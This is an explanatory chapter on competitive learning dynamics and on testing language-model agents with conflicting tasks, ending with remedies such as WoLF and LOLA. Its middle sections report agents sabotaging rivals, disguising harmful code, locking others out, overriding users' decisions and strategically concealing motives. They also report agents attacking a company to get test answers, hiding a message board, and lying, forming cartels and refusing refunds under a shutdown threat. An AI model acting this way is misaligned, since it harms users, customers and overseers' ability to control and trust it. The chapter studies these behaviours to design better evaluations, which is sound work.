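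Even a perfect table is incomplete evidence of progress, because it covers only opponents from one run. Simione and Nolfi distinguish local progress (against current opponents), historical progress (against past ones) and global progress (against all possible opponents, including new ones). To test agents against unfamiliar opponents, Miconi and Channon also match champions from separate runs. An agent that beats all its own ancestors but loses to unfamiliar opponents has adapted to the opponents in its own run. Exploitability tests check for the same weakness using newly trained attackers.

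### Hide-and-seek

The clearest sequence of strategies and counter-strategies comes from an OpenAI experiment described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with movable boxes and two ramps. At every time step, each hider gets a reward of 1 if the whole team is out of sight and $-1$ if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite rewards, and no agent is rewarded for touching an object. The seekers cannot move for the first 40 per cent of each episode.

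| Episodes of training | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers climb over the walls with ramps |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them before building |
| About 380 million | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
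| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

This fits the definition of an arms race well, because each strategy is useful only as a response to the one before it. A ramp is useless to a seeker until there are walls to climb. Baker and colleagues tracked the phases by measuring how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. The same sequence appeared in three separate runs. It also appeared when each agent had its own network, though this took more training.

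The hiders' reward kept falling after they had found the defence against box riding, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. Anyone tracking only rewards would have mistaken the hiders' last advance for a decline. Baker and colleagues also caution that rating systems such as Elo, while more reliable than reward, cannot show whether an improvement comes from a new strategy or from refining an old one.

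The agents' total harm to each other did not escalate either. The two sides' rewards are exact opposites, so with equal teams the hiders lose every point the seekers gain. In such a game, a rise in mutual obstruction could appear only in a measure outside the reward, such as time spent moving boxes.

How far the arms race went depended on the scale of training and the variety of the environment. The default model needed 132 million episodes, or 34 hours on a large computing system, to reach the stage where agents locked the ramps. With a quarter of the default batch size or less, it never reached that stage. Fewer phases appeared when the rooms and objects varied less. The experimenters had expected the race to end with the locked ramps. It continued only because the simulator let agents move themselves while standing on a box they were gripping.

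Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents had gained general skills by retraining them on five new tasks in the same world. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with untrained agents and with agents trained to seek out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks, two that required remembering locations and one that required placing boxes on marked sites. On a task that involved counting boxes that had moved out of sight, they did slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents. On the last task, building a shelter around an object, they learned slightly more slowly than the untrained agents and ended at the same level.

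That last result is surprising because the agents had spent hundreds of millions of episodes building shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the networks had mixed their skills together in a way that further training could not easily separate. When they tested agents from each phase of the race, performance on the memory tasks improved with training, but performance on the construction tasks did not follow the phases. An arms race can thus produce an impressive series of strategies without making the agents much better at other tasks.

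### Digital Red Queen

Language models can now take part in such a race by writing the competitors. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used the 1984 programming game Core War. Programs called warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, and the last one running wins. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponent's instructions, so a common attack is to plant an instruction that stops whichever program executes it. Core War has all four channels of interference found on the shared server, on a smaller scale.

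In each round, a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) repeatedly edits warriors, and a search procedure keeps the best of each behavioural type. The types differ in how many parallel processes a warrior starts and how much memory it touches. The search did much worse without this variety. The round's champion is the warrior that does best in a battle against the earlier champions, which stay unchanged. The experimenters could also limit the opponents to the last $K$ champions. With $K=1$, each new warrior faces only the previous champion.

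As a baseline, they evolved warriors in a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors could beat or draw with 96 per cent of the human-written ones. But each evolved warrior won or drew against only 28 per cent on average, so most had specialised in beating the opponent they trained against. A plot of success against the current rival would show such a specialist doing very well.

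Kumar and colleagues then ran 96 races from different starting warriors and tested the champions on 317 human-written warriors. On average, champions from later rounds beat or drew with a larger share of these warriors, at every history length tested. This is better evidence of progress than a tournament among the champions, because the human-written warriors took no part in the evolution. One of the strongest champions beat or drew with 85 per cent of the human-written warriors.

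Remembering more opponents also reduced cycling, which Kumar and colleagues measured by counting triplets of champions in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Increasing the history from one champion to ten cut these triplets by 77 per cent.

The race slowed as each new champion's pattern of wins and losses differed less from the last one's, and the fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The design explains part of the slowdown. The second champion makes up half of the next warrior's opponents, but the tenth makes up only a tenth, so each later round poses almost the same problem as the one before. Warriors from separate races also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. The design does not explain this similarity, which suggests that Core War rewards one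 general style of play. This convergence was weak and visible only across many races.

In Digital Red Queen, old champions never adapt, so warriors never face an opponent that is learning at the same time, whereas the two agents on a server do. This difference matters for prediction. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many agents evolve at once as a next step, which would bring back the stability problems of simultaneous learning.

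### Do arms races produce open-ended skill?

Many researchers hope that competing agents will keep setting each other harder problems and so become more capable without anyone designing their training tasks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a current example, a collection of language games called TextArena, in which play between copies of a model automatically adjusts the difficulty for social and strategic skills. Hide-and-seek and Digital Red Queen support part of this hope, because both produced strategies that the first generation could not have managed, without a teacher choosing the next task.

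Older results are much less encouraging. Simione and Nolfi surveyed earlier work on competitive evolution and found no demonstration of long-term global progress. The usual outcome was a cycle, which they explain with four strategies. One side uses A, which beats the other side's B. The other side switches to C, which beats A, and the first side answers with D. If B beats D, the other side returns to B and the first side returns to A. Each switch is an improvement against the current opponent, but after four switches both sides are back to their original strategies.

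Agents cycle partly because they forget, so the natural remedy is to keep testing them against old opponents. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano saw the side effects of this in 1998, when they evolved predator and prey robots. According to *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015), they found that testing against ancestors reduces cycling but gradually makes beating the ancestors more important than beating the current rival. Miconi and Channon add that robots evolved this way made more historical progress, meaning they were better at beating their own ancestors, but less global progress, since in some circumstances they lost to robots evolved without old opponents.

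Simione and Nolfi evolved predator and prey robots in populations of 80, taking ten robots at a time from each population and evolving them against ten varied opponents. They then ranked these ten together with the original 80 on their results against all 80 opponents, and kept the best 80. This step removed robots that had improved against their ten training opponents by getting worse against the other seventy. They report global progress over many generations, the first such demonstration with predator and prey robots. The robots' behaviour also became more complex over time, though performance sometimes improved without an increase in complexity.

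Some recent systems have similar protections. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), "Arms Race" is the name of a training scheme in which a controller faces only the latest adversary. An alternative scheme draws a random opponent from the full collection of adversaries at the start of each episode. In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and Persson (2026) have language models write both the agents' policies and the environments that expose their weaknesses. To prevent forgetting, they use an equilibrium mixture of all the policies so far instead of only the newest one.

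Memory cannot help once the environment has nothing left to discover. Baker and colleagues do not expect a seventh phase in their hide-and-seek world unless it is changed. Sun and colleagues illustrate the general point with a pursuit game without tools, in which no amount of competition will lead to tool use. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues go further and argue that innovation that keeps building on itself appears possible only outside two-player zero-sum games, in settings where agents can also cooperate, form relationships and learn from each other.

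The evidence therefore supports the claim that an arms race can raise skill while the agents keep meeting varied opponents, including old ones, and the environment still has unused possibilities, but not that this growth is open-ended. Changing the environment along with the agents relaxes the second limit. POET, a 2019 system, did this by evolving both together and moving solutions from one environment to another. Even in POET, people specified the reward (*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*).

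## Testing language-model agents with conflicting tasks

The hide-and-seek agents needed hundreds of millions of episodes to develop their strategies. Agents built on large language models can go through a similar series of strategies and counterstrategies in an afternoon, usually without any change to their weights.

Such an agent is a program that repeatedly shows a language model its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then carries out the action the model chooses, such as running a command. Engineers call this text the context. An agent that finds a rival's changes in a log file has that discovery in its context from then on. It can also write notes to a file and read them later. If $W$ stands for the model's weights and $c_t$ for the context at step $t$, then

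$$a_t\sim\pi_W(\,\cdot\mid c_t),\qquad c_{t+1}=u(c_t,a_t,o_{t+1}),$$

where $a_t$ is the action, $o_{t+1}$ is what the agent sees next, and $u$ is the rule for updating the context. Within a session $W$ usually stays fixed while $c_t$ changes at every step. The agent's policy at any moment therefore depends on the weights and the context together.

Many of the concepts from the earlier sections also apply to language-model agents, which can interfere with each other through all four channels, escalate, and get into arms races. Two agents that keep replacing each other's version of a program take the server round a closed loop. An operator can estimate a loop gain by counting how many more blocking actions an agent takes for each extra one taken against it.

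Language-model agents have no counterpart to the learning rate. A single line in a log can turn a cooperative agent hostile or end a conflict, so stability tests that rely on small steps near a fixed point do not apply. Neither do the convergence theorems for gradient learners and Q-learners. Random sampling makes runs differ, but no exploration schedule forces the agent to try actions that look bad. Nash equilibrium requires payoffs, and an instruction to migrate a program to another language does not specify the value of half a migration or how much damage to a colleague's work would be too much.

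How long an adaptation lasts depends on where the agent stores it. Closing a session erases the agent's context but not its saved notes. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies, describes agents that run continuously and can modify their own state. Each has a human owner, its own machine and persistent storage. A short test of such an agent covers only the early phase of its adaptation.

Deleting what agents have stored may not change how they behave. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and left messages for each other on a hidden board. OpenAI unknowingly cleared the board, and the agents eventually set it up again.

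### Three migrations of one backend

The most detailed public test of agents with conflicting tasks is Anthropic's, published in August 2026. In each episode, Anthropic started three copies of one Claude model on separate virtual machines (computers simulated in software). A fourth machine ran a Python backend, the server side of an application. One agent had to migrate this backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

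Every model quickly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing its work. The agents protected their own versions and sabotaged their rivals' with increasingly aggressive self-copying programs. They cut off each other's access, kept interrupting each other, and disguised harmful code as harmless or as another agent's work. Some of this behavior fits the definition of an arms race. For example, one Opus 4.8 agent disguised a program because it expected its rivals to search for that program.

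Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one refused to continue. It ended in a truce if all the agents agreed to a resolution, such as standing down. The fourth group was the runs that never settled.

| Model | How its runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most by force or not at all, with dozens still unsettled after four hours |
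| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours; some truces came only after one side had won by force |
| Mythos 5 | 98 per cent in a truce, mostly within two hours; some of these also came after force |

For Mythos 5, 98 per cent means 117 or 118 of the 120 runs. Anthropic counted some runs as truces even though an agent had locked out its rivals before reversing this and negotiating, so the figure does not show how rarely the agents fought. It notes that its Mythos models often locked out the others before they resolved the conflict productively. A more capable agent can carry out a forceful plan faster, so greater capability may shorten a conflict without making its start any less forceful.

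Agents could reach truces once they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. Many then wrote apologies into the shared code, removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" while it had not. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did worse because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

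### What a truce can hide

Some truces left the decision to a person, but in several Mythos 5 episodes the agents settled it themselves by agreeing to compare the performance of the three versions and give the winner control of the codebase. In Anthropic's example, the Rust agent proposed the contest because it expected Rust to win, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to be seen choosing measures that favoured its side. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and gave up the tasks their users had set.

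The three tasks were incompatible, so at least two users could not have got what they asked for. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) objects that the agents took over a decision that belonged to the users. A truce in which the agents stop and ask for instructions leaves that decision with the users. The 98 per cent figure includes both kinds of truce.

The agents may have had little alternative to a performance contest. They had no ready-made channel to each other, and they asked for human help by leaving requests in the code. Anthropic does not describe anyone answering. A contest may be a sensible way to avoid hours of sabotage when nobody replies, but it would be much harder to defend if a user could have settled the conflict in five minutes. The experiment cannot show whether the agents would have preferred a contest or a user's decision.

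The experiment also cannot show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use, because Anthropic assigned the incompatible tasks and the agents had full administrative control of the backend's machine. They needed that control to lock each other out. *The Agents Called a Truce* therefore compares the set-up to a stress test. Anthropic reports that something it saw in a real deployment inspired the design, but it does not describe the case.

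Using three identical agents also limits the conclusions. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of code the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. This similarity could make a truce easier, because a proposal that seems fair to one copy will probably seem fair to the others, but it could also make a conflict worse, because all three may escalate at once.

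One experiment suggests that a model which is peaceful among its own copies may not be peaceful among other models. *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026) describes five simulated worlds that the company Emergence AI set up to run for 15 days. In each of four worlds, one model controlled all the agents, while the fifth had agents based on different models. The agents had to gather scarce energy and were told not to steal, deceive, hoard or use violence. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no recorded crimes in their own world but did commit crimes in the mixed one. There was only one world of each kind, so this difference could be due to chance.

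### Congestion without hostility

Agents can obstruct each other just as badly without treating each other as enemies. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. To get their own jobs through, they wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one job for every 20,500 requests.

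The incentives resemble those of the load game, with frequent requests in place of heavy loads. A monitor that searched the agents' reasoning for plans to harm a rival might find none, but the damage would show up in measurements of the system, such as requests per accepted job.

The system might have been able to accept only 117 jobs in that time, in which case the extra requests were wasted but did not reduce the number of jobs accepted. A run in which each agent asked once and then waited would give a baseline. It is also unclear whether the agents raised their request rates in response to each other. Anthropic presents the case as a failure of conformity, in which similar agents all choose the same solution. If each agent chose 30 requests a second at the outset, the result was severe congestion but not escalation. A log of each agent's request rate over time would help to show whether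 they escalated.

### Simulated states

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, developed a score for escalation among language-model agents. They used models from 2023 or earlier, so their results are no longer a good guide to what current models would do, but their scoring method still shows what a measure of escalation can capture and what it can obscure.

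In each simulation, eight agents based on the same model governed fictional nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. Rivera and colleagues gave the nations histories and goals loosely based on those of real countries, and some of the nations wanted to change the existing world order. Every turn, each agent wrote down its private reasoning, then chose up to three actions, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, and could also send any number of messages. Another language model summarised the consequences. Each simulation started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers tested five models and ran each one ten times from each starting situation, for a total of 150 simulations.

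The score gives each action $2^x-4$ points, where $x$ is its severity level from 1 to 6. De-escalation scores $-2$, a neutral action 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and a nuclear action 60. A nation that takes one action each of de-escalation, posturing and non-violent escalation in a day scores 14. The day's score is the average over the eight nations.

All the models escalated at the beginning, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation later in any scenario. Average escalation scores were higher at the end than at the start in every group, although most increases were not statistically significant. The largest increase was in the neutral scenario, where GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Individual runs were hard to predict. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score rose by more than half in a single turn.

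Because the score adds up every action, many mild provocations can outweigh a few violent ones. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 took no violent or nuclear actions in any of its ten runs, while Llama-2-Chat averaged six violent actions and 0.4 nuclear ones per run. But GPT-4 took about three times as many actions altogether, and its average score was higher (9.78 versus 4.44). The total therefore makes GPT-4 look more dangerous, and the separate counts that Rivera and colleagues also publish are more informative.

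Military capacity rose steadily for every model in every scenario, even though the agents could have disarmed and so improved other variables such as political stability. Rivera and colleagues describe this as a sign of arms-race dynamics, and some agents justified attacks by citing a rival's weapons. But each nation's own goals could produce the same rise without any reaction to its neighbours, as with military spending before the First World War. Running one nation against the recorded actions of peaceful neighbours would help to separate the two explanations.

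GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, behaved the most extremely. About 7 per cent of its actions in the neutral scenario were nuclear, compared with about 0.2 per cent or less for the other four models. Rivera and colleagues had expected this model to be less careful. The gap suggests that further training after a model has learned to predict text can greatly change how it behaves in a conflict.

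### How training changes competition

Vending-Bench Arena, created by the AI testing company Andon Labs, offers more recent evidence on the effect of training. It is a competitive version of Vending-Bench 2. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that one agent in that benchmark runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. In Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location. The web page *Andon Labs*, which summarises Anthropic's published tests of Mythos Preview, describes an Arena prompt that threatens less profitable agents with shutdown.

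Anderson reports that several Claude models competing in Arena lied, threatened rivals, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds after Anthropic began training Claude to resist hostile agents. Anthropic attributed the conduct to this training and to training in business skills. It dropped both for Opus 4.8, and Anderson reports that the behaviour then disappeared.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deceptive or power-seeking conduct from Opus 4.8, although the testers had seen such conduct from Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The model still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors. It also performed worse, both in Arena and when it ran its business alone.

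The developer identified a cause, removed it and saw the behaviour decline, which is unusually direct evidence that a particular kind of training affects how an agent treats its rivals. This was not a controlled experiment, because Opus 4.8 also differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways. A cleaner test would compare two copies of one model, trained identically except for this component. The drop in performance also suggests a trade-off, since training an agent to resist exploitation may be hard to separate from training it to exploit others.

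The conduct returned in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Fable 5 planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, and how it lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set a benchmark record while breaking truces and ignoring refunds. Ranking models by profit would put Opus 5 first without accounting for the harm to its customers.

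The threat of shutdown may account for part of this behaviour. An agent that must finish ahead of its rival to survive benefits from any move that costs the rival more money than it costs the agent. An agent that only wanted money would have no reason to spend $10 to make its rival lose $50, but doing so improves the agent's rank. Running Arena with the same models and no threat would show how much of the aggression comes from the threat in the prompt.

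Few other tests of this kind exist. As of August 2026, Anderson could find only two sources of multi-agent evaluation in system cards, the reports developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks. The two were Vending-Bench Arena and a set of basic capability tests in the card for Opus 5.

### A test protocol

A useful test should show whether agents obstruct each other, what causes it and who is harmed. A team could build one around the migration task, using the original conflict as the main condition and changing one feature at a time.

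| Condition | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|
| One agent with one task | How long the work takes, and whether the agent does damage unprovoked |
| Three agents with separate backends on one small machine | How much obstruction comes from scarce capacity alone |
| Three agents with the same target language on one backend | How much comes from working on the same files without incompatible goals |
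| Incompatible tasks, with a person who answers within minutes | Whether the agents prefer asking to fighting |
| Incompatible tasks, without administrative control | How much of the harm depends on permissions |
| Incompatible tasks, with the rivals' recorded actions replayed | Whether an agent is responding to what its rivals do now |

Vending-Bench 2 provides a solo control for Vending-Bench Arena. For example, if a model lies to suppliers when it has no competitors, competition cannot be the only cause of the lying. The control should use the same wording, tools and time limit as the competitive version, except for the text describing the rivals. Otherwise, a difference in behavior could come from something else, such as a threat that appears in only one of the prompts.

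#### Varying the models

The team should test mixtures of models as well as copies of one. Five models can fill the three places in 35 ways, of which five use three copies of one model, 20 use two copies of one model and one of another, and ten use three different models. At 120 four-hour episodes each, testing all of them would take 16,800 hours of run time. To save time, the team could start with the models that an operator expects to meet in practice, and test each alongside two copies of another.

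Experimenters must rotate the target languages among the models. The Rust agent expected to win a performance contest, so a model that always received the Rust task would seem a better negotiator than it was. Start times should rotate too, because an agent that finishes early has completed work to defend.

#### Coding the outcomes

For each episode, the team should record how the conflict ended, the most harmful action before that, whether the agents undid the damage, and whether anyone asked a human. A single label such as "truce" would hide some of this information. With separate records, a lockout followed by an apology would count as both force and truce. As the comparison of GPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat showed, reporting the number of actions at each severity level is also better than publishing only a weighted total.

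Counts of harmful acts should be adjusted for how long the agents survive. In the Emergence AI worlds, agents based on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 crimes and those based on Grok 4.1 Fast committed 183. But the Grok agents were all dead within four days, while the Gemini agents survived for the full 15, so both worlds had about 46 crimes a day. The world with GPT-5-mini had only two crimes, but its agents did too little to keep themselves alive and died within a week. A low count of harmful acts is therefore a sign of success only if the agents also do their job.

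People who label the logs should not know which model produced them, and at least two should label a sample independently to check that they agree. A language model can help label large numbers of logs, but it should come from a different family than the agents because related models may share blind spots. Anderson warns that using such a grader in training may teach agents to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it, so the team should keep the test's grader out of training.

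#### How many episodes

The number of episodes needed depends on how rare the feared event is. If agents do something dangerous in 1 per cent of episodes, a run of 120 episodes has a 30 per cent chance of including no cases. With 300 episodes, the chance falls to 5 per cent. For common outcomes, 120 episodes give a fairly precise estimate. The 98 per cent truce rate for Mythos 5 has a confidence interval of roughly 93 to 99 per cent.

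Many tests have too few runs to compare models reliably. In simulations other than Arena, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. About 26 runs of each model would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if the observed rates are the true ones.

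The team should treat the episode, not the agent, as the unit of analysis, because three agents that react to each other are not three independent observations. It should also vary the wording of the instructions. Using one prompt for all 120 episodes would measure behaviour under that prompt precisely, but using ten wordings for 12 episodes each would also show whether the result depends on the wording. Rivera and colleagues caution that the details of their prompts probably influenced their agents' behaviour.

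#### Testing whether a truce lasts

To test whether a truce is stable, the team can restart one agent with its original instructions and an empty context. If the others have written the agreement into the shared code, the restarted agent may read it and comply. If the agreement exists only in the other agents' contexts, the conflict may begin again. The team can also repeat the test with a different model in the restarted agent's place, as happens when a company upgrades one of its agents.

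#### Harm to users

For every user, the log should record whether the agent completed the original task, how long the backend was unavailable, and whether harmful programs remained at the end. It should also record whether the agent told the user about the conflict before giving up the task, and who made the final decision. In commercial tests such as Arena, customers and suppliers count as well, so the team should record unpaid refunds and false statements alongside profit. Any published table should report these results in their own column, because agents that stop interfering with each other after ten minutes but drop two of the three tasks without telling the users would still score well for their treatment of each other.

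## Reducing instability and escalation

Cycling and escalation need different remedies, and a change that stops one can speed up the other. If two agents circle an equilibrium, the operator should change how they learn. If each agent's effort keeps driving up the other's, changing the learning speed only affects how soon they escalate, so the operator has to weaken the agents' effects on each other or limit what they can do.

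### Damping oscillations

A smaller learning rate is the cheapest remedy to try, but it works only if something already pulls the agents back towards the equilibrium. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, derive the limit. Suppose a disturbance near a fixed point would shrink at rate $a$ and rotate at rate $b$ if the agents learned continuously. Learning in steps then converges if

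$$\eta<\frac{2a}{a^2+b^2}.$$

In the two-disk conflict, $b$ is 1 and $a$ comes only from exploration, so without exploration no learning rate is small enough for stability. More exploration allows a larger learning rate but can change where the agents settle. A smaller learning rate makes training take longer.

Giving the agents different fixed learning rates does not stop the spiral. On the payoffs $xy$ and $-xy$, each update multiplies the area of the loop by $1+\eta_1\eta_2$, so the loop grows whichever agent learns faster. Changing the rates during the cycle does help. In WoLF ("win or learn fast"), an agent learns slowly while winning and quickly while losing.

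Suppose the loser learns twice as fast as the winner. While $x$ and $y$ are both positive, the agent that controls $x$ is winning, and learning follows $\dot x=y$ and $\dot y=-2x$. This keeps $2x^2+y^2$ constant, so agents that enter this quarter of the plane at distance $r$ from the equilibrium leave it at distance $r/\sqrt2$. The agents then swap roles, and their distance shrinks by the same factor in the next quarter. After a full turn, they are at a quarter of their original distance. To use WoLF, an agent has to know which payoff counts as winning, which is easy here because the equilibrium payoff is zero. Letcher and colleagues list WoLF among the methods that succeed in two-player games with two actions each.

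### Optimistic updates

Optimistic updates are a step-by-step version of the look-ahead rule that made the circling agents spiral inwards. An optimistic learner needs no knowledge of the equilibrium and acts as if its rival's last change were about to repeat:

$$x_{n+1}=x_n+\eta\,(2y_n-y_{n-1}),\qquad y_{n+1}=y_n-\eta\,(2x_n-x_{n-1}).$$

Suppose $x$ has stayed at 1 and $y$ has just fallen from 0.1 to 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary learners move to $(1,-0.1)$, and their squared distance from the equilibrium rises from 1 to 1.01. Optimistic learners extrapolate the fall in $y$ to $-0.1$, so they move to $(0.99,-0.1)$ and their squared distance falls to about 0.99.

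The same thing happens all the way round the circle. Since $y_n-y_{n-1}$ is roughly $-\eta x_n$, the update for $x$ is roughly

$$x_{n+1}\approx x_n+\eta y_n-\eta^2x_n .$$

The last term is the restraint that the game itself lacks. An ordinary step increases the squared distance by a fraction $\eta^2$. The extra term removes about $2\eta^2$, so the agents move inwards. In the long run, for rates up to 0.5, each update multiplies the squared distance by

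$$\frac{1+\sqrt{1-4\eta^2}}{2}.$$

At a rate of 0.1, the method halves the distance about every 137 steps, whereas ordinary learners double it about every 139. The method works up to a rate of about 0.58.

Extragradient learners get a similar effect by taking a trial step. Both agents take this step, measure their slopes at the new point, return to where they were, and then use those slopes to take the real step. This doubles the number of slope calculations. It also requires the agents to take the trial step together, which is easy in a simulator but hard between two companies' live systems.

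An optimistic agent needs only a record of its last slope, so it is easier to deploy. Its updates are noisier, because doubling one noisy measurement and subtracting another gives five times the variance, though most of the extra noise cancels at the next update. A more serious limit is that its success depends on the kind of game. Letcher and colleagues describe optimistic learning as successful in two-player zero-sum games of the $xy$ type, but it does not prevent runaway growth. In the effort example from the discussion of Richardson's equations, with a reaction strength of 1.2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the distance from the fixed point grows by 2 per cent per update for ordinary learners and 2.04 per cent for optimistic ones. Growth is slightly faster for optimistic learners because each forecasts that the other will push harder and responds by pushing harder too.

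### Containing runaway growth

In that example, the loop gain is 1.44. An operator who controls only the backup agent can bring it below 1 by cutting that agent's reaction strength from 1.2 to less than 0.83. A cut to just below 0.83 is not enough, because at 0.8 the pair is stable but the two efforts settle at 45 and 55. At 0.3 they settle at about 2.0 and 3.4. The operator could weaken the reaction by hiding the rival's load from the agent or by penalising quick increases in the agent's own load. Either change will also make the agent respond less to a rise in load unrelated to the rival, such as during a busy morning.

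The operator can also charge each agent for the harm its effort does to the other, which the learner ignores. This harm is 3 per unit of effort, and charging that amount changes the initial push towards effort from 1 to $-2$. With a reaction strength of 0.5, both agents then stop interfering. With a reaction strength of 1.2, they stop only if their efforts start below 10. Above that, their reactions to each other outweigh the charge and their efforts keep growing, so it is better to introduce the charge early.

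A cap on effort always stops the growth, but agents with a loop gain above 1 will climb to the cap and stay there, so the operator's choice of cap determines the outcome. At a reaction strength of 0.5, two agents that both stay at effort $M$ earn $-2M$ each, so a cap of 1 leads to half the loss of a cap of 2. But the cap also limits an agent that has a good reason for a heavy load.

Giving each agent separate resources removes the loop altogether but leaves some capacity idle, because neither agent can use the other's half of the server when it is free.

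### Learning that accounts for the rival's learning

An operator imposes all these remedies. With opponent shaping, each agent instead restrains itself out of self-interest. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea under the name LOLA. An ordinary learner improves its payoff against its rival's current policy, while a LOLA learner improves the payoff it expects after the rival's next update.

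Let $V^1$ and $V^2$ be the agents' payoffs and $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ the numbers they control. If agent 2 follows its own gradient, it will move by

$$\Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\frac{\partial V^2}{\partial\theta^2},$$

where $\eta$ is the look-ahead step, the learning rate that agent 1 attributes to agent 2. For a small step, agent 1's payoff afterwards is about

$$V^1+\Delta\theta^2\,\frac{\partial V^1}{\partial\theta^2}.$$

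Agent 1 can influence $\Delta\theta^2$, because the slope that agent 2 follows depends on $\theta^1$. Differentiating with respect to $\theta^1$ and keeping this influence gives the direction in which a LOLA agent moves:

$$\frac{\partial V^1}{\partial\theta^1}+\eta\,\frac{\partial V^1}{\partial\theta^2}\,\frac{\partial^2V^2}{\partial\theta^1\,\partial\theta^2}.$$

The added term multiplies how much agent 2's choice matters to agent 1 by how much agent 1's choice changes what agent 2 learns. Foerster and colleagues drop a second term, which arises because $\partial V^1/\partial\theta^2$ also depends on $\theta^1$.

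In the effort example with a reaction strength of 0.5, two ordinary learners stop at effort 2, where each has a slope of 0 and earns $-4$. An extra unit of the test agent's effort changes the backup agent's payoff by $0.5\times2-3=-2$, and an extra unit of the backup agent's effort raises the test agent's slope by 0.5. With a look-ahead step of 1, the added term is therefore $-2\times0.5=-1$, so the backup agent reduces its effort.

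If both agents use LOLA and have the same effort $x$, each follows the slope $-0.5-0.25x$. The slope is negative at every effort, so both agents reduce their effort to zero and earn 0. A look-ahead step of 0.5 would leave their efforts at about 0.67, so weaker shaping removes only part of the harm.

#### LOLA in repeated games

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, with agents that remember the last round. Each agent scores $-1$ a round if both cooperate and $-2$ if both defect. Ordinary learners averaged $-1.98$, while LOLA learners averaged $-1.06$ and in 81 per cent of cases learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. When the agents estimated their gradients from samples of play, the LOLA average was $-1.17$ and the share of tit-for-tat fell to 66 per cent. In repeated Matching Pennies, LOLA learners with exact gradients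 reached an even mix of heads and tails in 98.8 per cent of cases, and ordinary learners never did.

"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" also used the Coin Game, a small grid world in which an agent gains a point for taking any coin, but the other agent loses two points if the coin was its colour. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. With the paper's method, LOLA, about 80 per cent of the coins an agent took were its own colour. This fell to about 60 per cent when each agent had to infer the other's network from its behaviour, as agents outside a laboratory would have to.

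The computation LOLA needs also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for large language models. LOLA accounts for only one update ahead, and it assumes the rival is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped.

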